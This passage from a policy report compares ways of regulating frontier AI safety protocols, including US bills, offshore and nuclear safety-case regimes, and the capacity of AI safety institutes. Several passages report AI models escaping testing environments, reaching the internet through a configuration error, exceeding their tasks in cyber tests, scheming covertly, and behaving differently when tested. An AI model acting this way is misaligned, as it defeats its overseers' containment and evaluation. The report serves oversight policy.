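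The bill keeps much of the structure. A new regulator in the Commerce Department would set up a system for evaluating advanced models, independent verification organisations would do the checking, and the government could block a dangerous model. Hashim and colleagues report that it sets no binding federal safety standards, and they mention no power to order corrections to a weak protocol. Unless the bill includes such a power, federal law would still let B keep its two-day test, and any pressure to lengthen it would have to come from the states or from bad publicity.

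The MONITOR and SAFE AI Acts would avoid this problem by requiring approval of models or setting government standards for them.

### Anthropic's draft bill

Anthropic had been circulating a weaker alternative among lawmakers. Politico published the leaked draft on 16 October, and Hashim (2026) compared it with the July FRONTIER Act in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*. Both bills would have outside evaluators assess companies' models and practices, but evaluators under Anthropic's draft would need no licence and could certify themselves. The draft would never allow the Commerce Department to set standards for them or define what counts as a safe model.

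| | FRONTIER Act, July | FRONTIER Act, November | Anthropic's draft |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who assesses the largest developers | Verification organisations that the Under Secretary licenses | Verification organisations | Evaluators who certify themselves |
| Federal standards | Minimum requirements for protocols, of uncertain force | No binding safety standards | None, and no power to set them |
| Who can block a model | Commerce Secretary, by emergency order | The government | A federal court, if Commerce asks |
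| State laws on frontier safety | Overridden | Stronger laws survive | Overridden; states could not suspend models over catastrophic risks either |

To block a model, Commerce would have to petition a federal court and make a detailed case separate from anything an evaluator had found. The judge would decide every question without deferring to the department or the evaluators, and would have to consider how an order would harm the developer, its users and the public. Nathan Calvin, now at the advocacy group Encode, complained that the draft did not tell judges to consider the harm of leaving the model available. He also thought the draft would probably make it harder to get a court order against a frontier model than it is under existing law.

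Bullock repeated the warning about auditors, predicting that self-certified ones would compete on price and on how little they bothered their clients. Nat Purser of AVERI argued that a bill overriding state safety laws should at least create a federal system that can change over time. Under Anthropic's draft, only Congress could strengthen the rules.

Hashim credited the draft with better provisions than FRONTIER's on company security, models that escape containment and automated AI research. These are serious risks, and the July bill dealt with them thinly. But better provisions would not help much if the evaluators were weak and the department had to win a lawsuit before it could act.

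After the leak, Anthony Cimino, Anthropic's head of federal affairs, said that the wording on state laws was "not precise enough" and that the company would revise it. He also suggested that future policy proposals would address some of the other complaints. The reliance on courts fits Anthropic's 2024 argument against SB 1047, when the company doubted that officials knew enough to judge whether a protocol was adequate. It also fits the events of June. The writer Zvi Mowshowitz concluded that Anthropic worried more about enforcement against itself than about whether the government could enforce rules on everyone.

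That may be unfair, since a company that has just lost a model to an improvised order has good reason to want a judge involved. But the July bill already offered a hearing, put the burden of proof on the government and allowed later review by a court. Anthropic's draft would also require a judge's consent before anything happened, and would remove the weight given to the evaluators' findings, which would often be the best evidence the judge could get.

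### The auditor deadline of 31 December 2026

The White House task force on advanced AI wants frontier developers to hire external safety auditors by 31 December 2026, so some outside auditing may begin before Congress passes a law. Hashim and colleagues report this deadline but don't mention a standard that the auditors must meet or a penalty for missing the date.

If the task force sets no standard, the arrangement will resemble Anthropic's draft more than the FRONTIER Act, because nobody will license the auditors. A developer with less than a month to find an auditor may turn to an organisation it already works with. OpenAI, for example, had named four outside assessors in November. The audit could still be good, but each company would be choosing how strict its own audit was.

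### An industry body that needs government consent

Thomas, a student at Harvard Law School, proposes that developers write common rules together under government supervision. The proposal follows the example of FINRA, which more than 3,000 competing brokerage firms must join to trade. Industry fees fund its $1.3 billion budget. The SEC must approve major changes to its rules after public comment, which often takes a few months. FINRA examines its members and can fine, suspend or permanently bar them. Members can appeal to the SEC and then to a federal court.

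For AI, Congress would create a supervising agency, recognise the Frontier Model Forum as the industry body and require companies above certain thresholds to join it. In April 2026, every major frontier developer except xAI already belonged to the Forum. The companies would hold seats on its board alongside independent directors, and the agency would have the final say over rules and penalties.

The main attraction is that A and B would have to follow the same rule. Thomas argues that competition makes companies weaken their safeguards even when they would rather not, and that rivals who agree among themselves on stricter ones risk breaking antitrust law. A supervised body could set a minimum testing period for everyone and update its benchmarks without waiting for Congress. This design is co-regulation rather than enforced self-regulation, because the companies would write one common code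 instead of separate protocols.

B would also help write that code. If most members preferred two days of testing to four weeks, A could lose the argument and two days would become the industry's official rule. The 1994 "odd-eighths" scandal in finance is a warning. Share dealers avoided quoting certain prices, which kept their margins wide, and the SEC responded by requiring seats for the public on the governing board.

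Thomas accepts that an AI body with perhaps a dozen members would concentrate power, since each member would have far more influence than an ordinary brokerage has. As remedies, Thomas proposes strong independent directors, protection for whistleblowers and an agency willing to intervene. But a regulator can watch a dozen companies more closely than 3,000. In a post about the proposal, *Adapting Financial Regulation’s Institutional Model for Frontier AI*, Thomas says many details of adaptation and governance are still unspecified. The most important is probably how many votes the independent directors would have.

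### Legal protection for following a recognised protocol

A legislature can also encourage good protocols by offering developers protection from lawsuits. California's SB 813, which was pending in April 2026, would create a commission to license independent verification organisations. A developer that passed their checks would get some protection from liability. Another proposal, which Thomas calls "private governance", would protect companies that join private bodies certified by the government. If one member's safety failure led the government to decertify the body, all the members would lose their protection, so each would have a reason to watch the others.

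Participation is voluntary in both schemes. B could decline the offer and keep its two-day test, or look for the most lenient body that the government had certified. The reward may also be weakest for the worst risks. Thomas argues that developers discount liability for a catastrophe because the damages would bankrupt them anyway, and a company that already ignores a risk of being sued won't give up much to remove it. Protection from ordinary lawsuits would be worth more to developers, but people with ordinary injuries would then lose their claims.

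### Approval only above a capability threshold

A regulator could require only developers whose models have dangerous capabilities to get approval. Every developer would publish its protocol and follow it. If one of a developer's models crossed a threshold, such as one for help with biological weapons, the developer would need official approval of the relevant part of its protocol before releasing that model.

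Thomas gives an example of how such a trigger could work under an industry body. If a model scores above a set level on a biological-risk benchmark, its developer must submit results from further tests before release. If those results are inadequate, the developer must improve the safeguards or withhold the model. A developer that released the model anyway would face fines and a suspension. If a public regulator applied the same trigger to protocols, it could spend its limited time on the few that matter most.

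The weakness of this design is that it relies on the first test. A developer that runs this test itself has a reason not to try very hard, because a low score means no review. The approval process would also tend to start at a bad time, when the model is finished, a release date is set and a competitor is about to launch. Google DeepMind's alert thresholds suggest a partial solution. If B had to apply when a model came near the danger level, the regulator would have more time to read the protocol. Someone other than B should also repeat a sample of the tests.

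The FRONTIER Act avoids the testing problem by basing its tiers on computing power and money, which are much easier to check. But a developer's revenue is a poor guide to what its models can do. A company that had spent $20 billion on AI and earned $4 billion in three years would not need a licensed verifier, however dangerous its latest model was.

### The designs compared

| Design | Who writes | Who judges | When | Sanction |
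|---|---|---|---|---|
| Power to object | Developer | Regulator, if it steps in | Usually after the protocol takes effect | Order to change the protocol; penalty for refusing |
| EU code of practice and AI Act | Developer | AI Office, against the Act's duties | Any time after the developer submits the protocol | Fines; restriction, withdrawal or recall of the model |
| Approval by default | Developer | Regulator, within a deadline | Before the protocol takes effect | Refusal, which keeps the protocol from taking effect |
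| Licensed verification (July FRONTIER Act) | Developer | Private organisation with a federal licence | At least every six months | Published criticism; fines for obstruction; emergency order if catastrophe is imminent |
| Self-certified evaluation (Anthropic's draft) | Developer | Outside evaluator; a court decides whether to block a model | Court decides before any block | Court order against the model |
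| Industry body on the FINRA model | Developers together, with independent directors | Supervising agency | Before major rules take effect; after minor ones do | Fines, suspension or exclusion from the industry |
| Legal protection | Developer or a private body | Private body with a government licence or certificate | Before the protection applies | Loss of protection from lawsuits |
| Approval above a capability threshold | Developer | Regulator | After a model crosses the threshold and before its release | Ban on release without approval |

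## Accepted safety cases in offshore, chemical and nuclear regulation

None of the AI laws described so far has run long enough to show whether official approval of a developer's protocol makes its models safer. Other dangerous industries have a much longer record. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) dates the first formal British safety cases to the nuclear industry in 1965. British regulators have accepted or refused oil companies' safety cases since the 1990s. This offshore regime is the closest precedent for protocol approval. The company writes the safety case, a public body decides whether it is good enough, and a company that ignores its accepted safety case commits a crime.

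### Piper Alpha and the Cullen report

Piper Alpha was an oil and gas platform in the North Sea, north-east of Aberdeen. On the evening of 6 July 1988, workers started a pump without knowing that the day shift had removed its safety valve for maintenance. Gas escaped through a temporary cover and exploded. The fire walls could resist burning oil but not an explosion, and two neighbouring platforms kept pumping oil into the shared pipelines while Piper Alpha burned. The disaster killed 167 people, many of whom had waited in the accommodation block for helicopters that could not land in the smoke.

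Lord Cullen, a Scottish judge, led the public inquiry and reported in November 1990. The platform's permit system should have warned the night shift about the missing valve, but Cullen found that staff often did not follow it. A government inspector who visited in June 1988 did not notice this, and Cullen thought the inspection far too superficial to test whether the platform was safe. The offshore rules of the time mostly prescribed equipment and construction, so an operator could comply without working out what a gas explosion next to the control room would do.

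After an explosion at a chemical works in Flixborough killed 28 workers in 1974, and a plant at Seveso in Italy released dioxin in 1976, European governments agreed on common rules for major hazards. From 1984, Britain required its most hazardous onshore sites to write safety reports, but did not require them offshore.

Cullen made 106 recommendations, and the government agreed to all of them. The central one was that operators should submit a safety case for each installation, for a regulator to accept. Another was to move responsibility for offshore safety from the Department of Energy, which also promoted oil production, to the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), Britain's workplace safety regulator. The first safety case regulations took effect in 1993.

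### What the operator submits

The current rules, *The Offshore Installations (Offshore Safety Directive) (Safety Case etc.) Regulations 2015*, involve the regulator while a new production platform is still being designed. The operator sends in a design notification early enough for the plans to be changed. The regulator normally has three months to raise concerns, and must reply even if it has none. The operator must take the comments into account but does not need consent at this point.

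The safety case itself must arrive at least six months before a production platform starts operating, or three months before the owner of a mobile drilling rig moves it into place, unless the regulator agrees to a shorter period. It must contain enough detail to show that:

- the company's management system will keep the company and its contractors within the law
- someone sufficiently independent audits that system
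- the company has identified every hazard that could cause a major accident
- it has assessed how likely each accident is and how bad it would be, and has suitable measures to control the risk

The operator must also have an independent verifier examine the equipment on which safety depends. Verifiers may not check anything they have been responsible for. When submitting the case, the operator must state that, having considered any reservations the verifier recorded, it finds its list of critical equipment and its maintenance plans suitable. The regime therefore combines private verification with official acceptance, whereas most of the American AI bills provide for only one.

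HSE and the energy ministry assess most cases jointly, as the Offshore Major Accident Regulator. HSE publishes the criteria in its *Assessment Principles for Offshore Safety Cases (APOSC)*. Specialists each take a topic and raise "assessment issues" for the company to answer. Under the regulator's *Framework Diagram* (2022), staff should watch whether late or inadequate answers threaten the decision date, which they can extend only if the company agrees. The regulator can also send a case back, according to its *Competent Authority Portal ('CAP') Industry User Guidance for Safety Cases* (2025).

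Acceptance means the regulator is satisfied with the company's approach to finding and controlling its hazards. It does not certify that the platform is safe, and it leaves responsibility for safety with the company. British officials prefer "acceptance" to "approval" for that reason.

An offshore safety case normally covers a single installation, while an AI safety protocol covers everything a developer does. Offshore companies may also have to write a "corporate major accident prevention policy", which is closer to a protocol, but the regulator's formal acceptance applies to the installation's safety case. That case describes the company's management as well as the physical installation. Offshore acceptance is therefore a precedent for something between protocol approval and a model licence. It is a weaker precedent for approving a company's general rules without examining any particular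 model.

### Following the case and changing it

Once the regulator has accepted a case, the company must follow the procedures in it that may affect people's safety or the environment. It can be convicted for departing from them even if nobody gets hurt. The 2015 regulations allow two defences. The company can prove that following the procedure would not have been in the interests of safety and that there was no time to revise the case. Or it can prove that someone else's failure to cooperate caused the breach, even though the company took all reasonable precautions. An AI law would need something like the first defence, because a developer might discover halfway through a promised test that the test was dangerous, perhaps because the model was using it to get onto the internet.

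A company can make small revisions without the regulator's agreement, but it needs that agreement for a material change and must usually submit the change three months ahead. The regulations specify whether some changes are material. Moving a production platform to a new location always is, and drilling a well never is. A statute on AI protocols could similarly specify that removing a safeguard test is always a material change.

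For work on a well, the company gives the regulator 21 days' notice, or ten for some smaller jobs, and may not start if the regulator objects. Offshore law therefore requires the regulator's acceptance for the installation as a whole, but uses a power to object for work that happens often. AI proposals usually treat these two designs as alternatives.

The company must thoroughly review the case at least every five years and send the regulator a summary. The first regulations required companies to resubmit every case for acceptance after three years. The government dropped that requirement in 2005, which left inspectors with less paperwork to assess.

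The regulator can also reopen a case by ordering a revision, if it explains why one is necessary and gives the company at least 28 days. If it rejects the revision, it can suspend the case, and the installation may not operate until the regulator lifts the suspension. It can also prohibit operation if it thinks the proposed measures against a major accident are insufficient. If the company does something that significantly increases the risk of a major accident, it must reduce the risk as far as is reasonably practicable, stop the work if necessary, and tell the regulator within 24 hours.

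### Chemical plants and nuclear sites

*Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl et al., 2024) lists onshore and offshore petrochemical sites together as places where a regulator must approve a safety case before operation. This is right offshore but too strong onshore. Under the Control of Major Accident Hazards Regulations (COMAH), operators of the most hazardous sites send the authorities a safety report. The operator of a new site must wait for the authorities' conclusions before starting up, but the authorities do not accept or refuse the report. They must prohibit operation if the measures against major accidents are seriously deficient, so the burden is on them to find a serious fault. A mediocre report can stay in place while they ask for improvements.

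Nuclear regulation gives officials more control than offshore or chemical regulation. A company needs a site licence with 36 standard conditions, and the Office for Nuclear Regulation can require its consent before each important stage, such as construction, commissioning or restarting a reactor after a maintenance shutdown. The conditions also let the office approve some of the company's own written arrangements, which the company then cannot change without further approval. This power is very close to what Braithwaite proposed, although the office uses it selectively.

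| | Offshore installations | Onshore chemical sites | Nuclear sites |
|---|---|---|---|
| Company's document | Safety case for each installation | Safety report for each of the most hazardous sites | Safety cases and written arrangements under a site licence |
| Regulator's decision | Acceptance before operation | Conclusions on the report, without acceptance | Licence, then consent at stages the regulator chooses |
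| Important changes | Fresh acceptance | Company revises the report and informs the authorities first | Depends on the danger; the riskiest need official agreement |
| Duty to follow the text | Yes | General duty to take all measures necessary | Yes, through the licence conditions |

In 2005, staff at a reprocessing plant on the Sellafield nuclear site found that about 83,000 litres of highly radioactive liquid had leaked from a broken pipe, probably over many months. The liquid stayed inside a sealed concrete cell and injured nobody, but a court fined the plant's operator £500,000 for breaking its licence conditions. The main civil penalties in the final version of SB 1047 would have applied to a comparable failure at an AI company only if it had posed an imminent threat.

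The same year, a petrol tank overflowed at the Buncefield fuel depot north of London. The vapour exploded and injured more than forty people. Buncefield came under the strictest tier of COMAH, but the industry's hazard assessments for such depots had concentrated on burning pools of fuel, and no one had predicted an explosion that violent. Petrol is one of the most familiar hazardous substances, so the example is discouraging for anyone who hopes AI developers will list all their hazards in advance.

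### Did acceptance make platforms safer?

No accident on the scale of Piper Alpha has happened on a British offshore installation since 1993. That is consistent with the regime working, but such disasters are too rare for the absence of another to show that it does. British companies had produced gas from the North Sea for about 26 years before the regulations and had one such disaster. If the rate had stayed at one in 26 years, there would have been roughly a 28 percent chance of none in the 33 years that followed.

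Leaks of oil and gas are a better measure, because they are far more common and any large one could have started a fire. Reported leaks fell a long way over the two decades after Cullen, though unevenly. HSE counted 61 major or significant leaks in the year to March 2009 and 85 in the following year. But HSE started its leak database only in October 1992, after Cullen had called for one. No comparable series covers the years before the reforms, so nobody can say how much leaks were already falling.

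Accepted safety cases have not always ensured that companies maintain their safety equipment. Between 2004 and 2007, HSE inspected nearly 100 offshore installations to see how well companies maintained the equipment that prevents major accidents. It found serious weaknesses, including safety systems that failed their tests and senior managers who did not give maintenance enough priority. All of these companies needed an accepted safety case to operate. HSE found the problems by going offshore and testing equipment, and could not have found them by reading more documents.

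Comparisons between countries favour the regime, with complications. The American commission on the 2010 Deepwater Horizon blowout reported that offshore workers died more than four times as often per hour worked in American waters as in European ones from 2004 to 2009, though many of the same companies operated in both. American regulation relied heavily on detailed government rules. But most offshore deaths come from falls, cranes, vehicles and helicopters, so a low death rate is weak evidence about explosions. The European rate is also weak evidence about safety cases in particular, since Norway, which has a good record, gives consent at set stages and holds companies responsible for their own systems of control, without accepting a safety case for each platform. The comparison supports goal-based regulation with a strong regulator more than it supports acceptance.

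The effect of acceptance is also hard to separate from the other changes that followed Piper Alpha. Before the inquiry had finished, oil companies began moving shutdown valves, improving permit systems and protecting accommodation from smoke. The industry later estimated its early spending at about £1 billion. HSE took over from a ministry with a conflict of interest, workers had already gained elected safety representatives, and new rules on fires and explosions followed in 1995. People working offshore also remembered the 167 deaths. To isolate the effect of acceptance, the government would have had to exempt some platforms from the scheme, which no minister could have defended.

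*Safety cases for frontier AI* acknowledges that there is "little empirical evidence" that safety cases work in any industry, though it notes that practitioners mostly think they do. Practitioners may well be right, since they see hazards come to light while a case is being written, but many of them also write safety cases for a living, which could bias their judgment. The record shows that an industry can keep operating under an acceptance regime for more than thirty years, but it doesn't show how many accidents acceptance prevented.

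### The Nimrod safety case

The best-documented failure comes from military aviation. On 2 September 2006, a Royal Air Force Nimrod reconnaissance aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan shortly after refuelling in the air, and all fourteen people on board died. Fuel had most likely reached a very hot air pipe, which the designers had put much too close to the fuel.

BAE Systems wrote the Nimrod aircraft's safety case for the Ministry of Defence between 2001 and 2005, with QinetiQ as independent adviser. The safety case was meant to find hazards like the one that killed the crew. Charles Haddon-Cave, the lawyer who led the official Nimrod Review, concluded in 2009 that a competent safety case would have identified the danger and that the crew would have lived.

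Haddon-Cave blamed people's attitudes more than any missing technique. The Nimrod had flown for over thirty years, so almost everyone assumed it was safe and thought the safety case only had to document this. BAE left about 40 percent of the hazards "open" and about 30 percent "unclassified", but gave its customer the impression that the work was finished. The ministry's project team did not read the reports carefully enough to notice, and QinetiQ endorsed work it had not properly checked.

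The Nimrod is weak evidence against safety cases in general, because it had nothing like the offshore system of review. The ministry owned the aircraft, commissioned the safety case and decided whether it was good enough, and no outside regulator had a stake in challenging it. Haddon-Cave recommended much shorter safety cases, written by people who know the equipment, and an independent military aviation authority, which the government set up in 2010. The Review is a strong argument against letting a company or ministry accept its own safety case. It also gives regulators reason for caution, because QinetiQ was supposed to be independent and still let the case through.

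### Leveson's criticism and the replies

In 2011, Nancy Leveson, an engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, objected more generally that people who set out to argue that a system is safe will look for evidence that it is, and tend to overlook or explain away evidence that it isn't. Psychologists call this confirmation bias. Engineers already try to build safe systems and to convince themselves that they have succeeded, so Leveson thought the value of a safety analysis comes from trying to show how the system could cause harm.

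The Nimrod safety case fits this description well, but it can't show that the format was to blame, because the people who wrote it already believed the aircraft was safe. They might have filled in a government checklist just as carelessly.

One defence of safety cases is that a system is assumed unsafe until someone argues convincingly that it is safe, as in *Safety cases for frontier AI* by Buhl and colleagues. Another is that an explicit argument gives critics specific claims to challenge, which a set of test results does not. Both points are fair, but they depend on a reviewer who actually challenges the argument. The paper concedes that reviewers have to use subjective judgment and will sometimes pass an inadequate case. It adds that safety cases can be long, technical and partly secret, which makes it hard for the public to tell whether the regulator is doing its job.

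Feakins and colleagues, safety assurance researchers at the University of York, argue that a proper safety case begins with hazard analysis early in the design and continues until the system is retired. A team that has logged hazards from the first day has much less room to invent a reassuring story at the end. Feakins and colleagues accept that a badly made case becomes "paper safety", a bureaucratic exercise that confirms what everyone wanted to hear. They doubt one popular remedy, the "risk case", which would argue that a system is dangerous. Some AI researchers have suggested reviewing risk cases alongside safety cases, but Feakins and colleagues point out that the idea was originally meant to replace safety cases and that the Ministry of Defence considered and rejected it.

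That rejection leaves open whether someone should write the opposing argument. If Leveson is right about how people reason, a regulator should either employ a person to argue against each safety case or require the company to do so. Offshore law requires independent verification of equipment, which is useful but narrower than an argument against the whole case.

### Safety cases reach AI developers

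Researchers began adapting the method to frontier AI in 2024. Clymer and colleagues proposed a framework for arguing that a model is unlikely to cause a catastrophe if a developer deploys it in a particular setting. In October, Buhl and colleagues discussed how developers and regulators might use such arguments. The simplest of these arguments is an "inability argument", which holds that a model can't cause serious harm because it isn't capable enough. AISI also took up the subject that year, and its researchers have since sketched an inability argument for cyberattacks and a case based on AI control, meaning safeguards intended to work even if the model tries to get round them. Anthropic and Google DeepMind included safety cases in their protocols.

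Feakins and colleagues think the literature on AI safety cases uses the term but omits much of the method. By their account, most AI safety cases argue that a finished model is safe because tests have not found anything seriously wrong with it. An aircraft maker has to explain the engineering decisions that make a crash unlikely, and a prototype that hasn't crashed is not enough evidence. Feakins and colleagues want AI developers' safety cases to cover the whole life of a model, including the choice of training data, the training methods and the organisation around it. They also found a safety case sketch that placed evidence directly under the claim that a system posed no risk of a new kind of cyberattack, with no argument connecting the two.

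Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, has argued that safety cases harm developers' reasoning and that developers should concentrate on collecting evidence instead. Feakins and colleagues reply that collecting evidence about risk throughout development is what a safety case is for. That answers his objection for the method they describe, but his worry still applies to a case that a company assembles in the two weeks before a release.

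On 28 September 2026, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* moved the safety case to an earlier stage by announcing that structured safety documentation should be required before any frontier reinforcement learning run continues. Reinforcement learning is the stage of training in which a model learns from rewards for what it does. The company called full safety cases an "aspirational north star" and doubted that they could yet be as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power.

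The guidelines address Leveson's problem. As 卜 reports in *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, written for a Chinese financial news site, another member of the team must look for weaknesses in the safety case and assess the risk separately in a dissent report, which the training team must answer. The case then goes to senior leaders, including the head of safety and the chief scientist, each of whom can veto the run. The company must have a plan to pause every affected run if a new discovery, such as a security flaw, could invalidate the case. Auditors should get enough access to check that the case's contents are true.

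OpenAI published this while training of its most capable models was on hold. It had paused training on 20 September, after a research model exploited a configuration error to reach the internet, and resumed on 1 October. By 18 November, when OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* appeared, the company was using safety cases to help manage its models. Each model and its safeguards had to pass a review before moving from research to use by employees, and another before public release. EconoTimes' *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident* reports that the company had delayed some models as a result, including GPT-6.1 Astra.

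OpenAI's internal process is stronger than the unspecified "governance function" in Google DeepMind's protocol. The dissent report may be its best idea, provided the dissenter's career doesn't suffer. But OpenAI still writes the case, accepts it and decides when the acceptance has lapsed. In that respect, the process is more like the Nimrod's arrangements than the North Sea's. The executives who hold the vetoes also want the training run to succeed.

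### What carries over to frontier models

An offshore operator has to identify every hazard that could cause a major accident. It can draw on decades of experience with gas, pressure, fire and bad weather, though Buncefield shows that even long experience leaves gaps. AI developers do not yet agree on which hazards to include. According to Feakins and colleagues, Clymer and colleagues counted only catastrophes, with thousands of deaths or billions of dollars in damage, while Buhl and colleagues took a broader view. Feakins and colleagues ask when a fault such as a badly specified goal becomes a hazard that the developer must address, and who should decide. A regulator that accepts safety cases has to answer these questions before it receives the first one. Otherwise, each developer will define hazards as the ones it can most easily dismiss.

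Platforms also change slowly enough for a review every five years to make sense. A frontier model may be out of date within a year, and users can make it more capable by giving it new tools. *Safety cases for frontier AI* suggests building limits into the case. The developer would allow in advance for a year of improvements in tools and prompting and for a certain amount of extra training, and would have to write a new case once the model exceeded those allowances. This is a sensible equivalent of the material change offshore, and arguably a better one, because the case defines in advance when it stops being valid. It works only if the developer can measure how much more capable the model has become.

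The shortage of data is harder to overcome. An offshore engineer can look up how often a type of valve fails and combine such figures to estimate the risk for the platform. In the AI sketch, the risk is unacceptable if the yearly probability of an event that kills at least 1,000 people is 1 in 10 million or higher. Nobody could confirm by observation that a model met that limit, because 95 percent confidence would require about 30 million years of operation without such an event. The developer has to rely on the argument that the model lacks the necessary capabilities, which gets weaker as models improve.

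Once a model is capable enough to be dangerous, the evidence concerns safeguards and behaviour, and the numbers are hard to interpret. Feakins and colleagues cite an experiment in which OpenAI and the testing organisation Apollo Research reduced scheming, in which a model covertly pursues aims of its own, from over 10 percent to under 1 percent. They suggest a developer might treat the remainder as residual risk and decide whether to accept it. However, a rate of misbehaviour in tests is not a probability of disaster, and a model, unlike a valve, may behave differently when it can tell it is being tested. The British standard of "as low as reasonably practicable" doesn't solve this problem. Feakins and colleagues hope the standard can help, but they observe that even a tiny chance of human extinction seems to make the severity infinite. A company can't show that a precaution costs grossly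 more than it is worth without a usable figure for the harm.

Near misses, which AI companies are beginning to have in quantity, could eventually supply some of the missing data, as leaks did offshore. In November 2026, California's attorney general sued OpenAI, alleging that its agents had escaped from testing environments in at least 80 incidents, EconoTimes reported. If every developer had to report such escapes using the same definitions, a regulator could see whether containment was improving and compare the record with the predictions in each safety case. HSE started its leak database a few months before the safety case regulations took effect. An AI regulator would do better to start several years before its own rules take effect, so that it has a baseline.

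Several parts of the offshore regime do not depend on physics or accident statistics. A regulator can require a developer to follow its accepted text, to get consent before removing a safeguard, to stop when the case no longer holds, and to let an independent verifier record reservations. It can comment on plans before a training run, as the offshore regulator comments on designs before construction begins. It can also check whether reviewers have read a safety case closely, which the reviewers of the Nimrod safety case had not done.

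For the most capable models, the regulator could not honestly accept a safety case in the sense that HSE accepts one for a gas platform. It could reasonably accept an inability argument for a weaker model if the tests are good. For a model that might help build a biological weapon or evade its developer's control, the regulator would often have to either refuse the case or accept it knowing it was incomplete. It could accept an incomplete case for a limited purpose, such as closely monitored use by a few hundred employees, and ask for more evidence before each wider release. Nuclear regulators already work in stages like this, and OpenAI's own reviews follow a similar sequence without an outside regulator.

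## Whether AI safety institutes could judge and approve protocols

HSE can refuse an oil company's safety case because its own specialists know enough about gas, fire and structures to find the weak points. A regulator of AI protocols would need people who know frontier models equally well. The obvious government candidates are Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). Both test frontier models before release, but neither can approve or refuse anything.

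### Britain's AI Security Institute

*Introducing the AI Safety Institute*, the UK government's 2023 founding document for AISI, describes the institute as "not a regulator". AISI would not use its tests to certify any system as safe or be responsible for release decisions, and companies would share information with it voluntarily. It would test whether models could help people carry out cyberattacks or make weapons, how they might harm society, how well their safeguards held up, and whether people might lose control of them. Ministers accepted that such tests might not reveal everything a model could do or prove that its safeguards worked.

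Peter Kyle's plan to make AISI independent of ministers never became law. AISI's two directors sent de Zoete and Burnikell's *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute* (2026) in November, and the letter's web page still places the institute in the science department that Burnham dissolved. AISI's vice-chair, Jade Leung, is also security adviser to the government's AI Taskforce, according to the Cabinet Office's *Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute* (2026). Ministers seem to listen to AISI. After receiving the directors' letter, Burnham committed to pushing for major safeguards before the 2027 G20 summit, as Barker (2026) reports in *What can Andy Burnham actually do about AI risks?* This closeness helps an adviser, but a body that might have to refuse a protocol while ministers were courting the developer's investment would need more independence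 from them.

By 2024, the government had allocated £400 million to AISI until the end of the decade, according to *Getting the UK’s Legislative Strategy for AI Right* (2024), a joint position paper convened by the Tony Blair Institute for Global Change. That is roughly £60 million a year if spread evenly. AISI has over a hundred technical experts.

Companies have given AISI deep access. Anthropic let it test Mythos 5 without the cyber safeguards used in the company's general releases, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). AISI had deliberately given the model internet access, and in nine of 43 runs the model went beyond its task in ways that affected real people and organisations. AISI reported the incident in August and paused its riskiest cyber tests. By 1 October it had tightened internet access, added live monitoring and reconsidered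 how it designs the tests, and could resume most of its work, according to AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026). The pause didn't stop any company from releasing a model. If releases had depended on those tests, developers would have had to wait weeks, or the regulator would have had to decide without the results.

AISI cannot compel a company to share a model, and in September it lost access to new models for political reasons. *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) reports that the White House asked American developers to withhold new models from AISI until US agencies had finished their own reviews. AISI regained access after 17 days. A British statute could have required the companies to share the models, but they would then have had to choose between obeying it and complying with the White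 House's request.

### The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation

CAISI is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a Commerce Department agency that has no tradition of punishing companies. Developers submit models to CAISI voluntarily. A Senate bill would write the centre into law but would only direct it to develop voluntary testing standards, according to Roll Call's *Sen. Maria Cantwell looks to federal testing role in AI safety framework* (2026). Congress provided up to $10 million for the centre in 2024, when it was called the US AI Safety Institute. The Great American AI Act would have authorised ten times as much every year.

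The White House's framework for testing models was still secret in mid-October. Conner (2026) noted in *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration’s New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* that outsiders did not know which models the framework covered or whether it stopped developers from sharing models with foreign governments. Without published criteria, nobody outside government can tell how much weight CAISI's test results carry.

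OpenAI's June blueprint would make a CAISI evaluation compulsory before release. The Institute for Security and Technology notes that CAISI still could not block a model, and that the developer could release it if CAISI missed the deadline. The requirement would therefore be effective only if CAISI had enough staff to finish evaluations on time. Eight days after the blueprint, Anthropic proposed a system modelled on aviation that would let the government block or reverse the deployment of a model that failed its tests.

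### How many reviewers approval would take

The number of reviewers needed depends on how many developers the law covers and how often they revise their protocols. The Institute for Security and Technology counts roughly five frontier labs, while METR's comparison includes twelve companies. Anthropic has averaged about three versions of its protocol a year since 2023, well below its pace in early 2026, when versions came five weeks apart.

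The table assumes that each reviewer works 220 days a year and that each review takes five specialists six weeks, or 150 person-days. That is five times what an innovative mine plan took in Braithwaite's day, which seems reasonable for a document that covers biology, cybersecurity and model behaviour.

| Workload | Reviews a year | Full-time reviewers |
|---|---|---|
| Five developers, three versions a year each | 15 | About 10 |
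| Twelve developers, three versions a year each | 36 | About 25 |
| Twelve developers, a new version every five weeks | 125 | About 85 |

In theory, AISI could handle the second workload with a quarter of its technical staff. The third would occupy most of the technical staff and leave few people to test models or do research. A rule that allowed minor edits without approval would reduce the work, but these figures exclude lawyers, inspectors, appeals and any testing.

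An established regulator gives a better idea of how many staff would be needed in full. Britain's Office for Nuclear Regulation has more than 600 staff for about 35 licensed sites, or roughly 17 per site. At that ratio, a regulator of twelve AI developers would need about 200 people. A nuclear site has far more equipment to inspect than an AI company, but it changes much more slowly.

Funding the regulator would probably be easier than staffing it. The nuclear office recovers most of its costs from the companies it regulates, and frontier developers could afford similar fees. But the regulator would be competing with those same developers for staff. Cavanaugh and Camilleri note that AISI has attracted good people despite paying less than the private sector. Many of them may have come to do research, though, rather than to review repeated revisions of a company's protocol.

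### ControlAI's proposal and the Tony Blair Institute's objection

ControlAI, a campaign group, wants to turn AISI into a regulator. Its *A New Regulator for Advanced AI Systems* would require developers to have a licence to train a model using more than 10²⁵ operations, and to submit a detailed plan for reducing risk, including procedures for shutting down a system that became too dangerous. An AI Security Board, advised by a Scientific Advisory Group, would set the thresholds and could order shutdowns. Large data centres and businesses building on licensed models would also need licences, although applications that added no significant capability would get theirs automatically.

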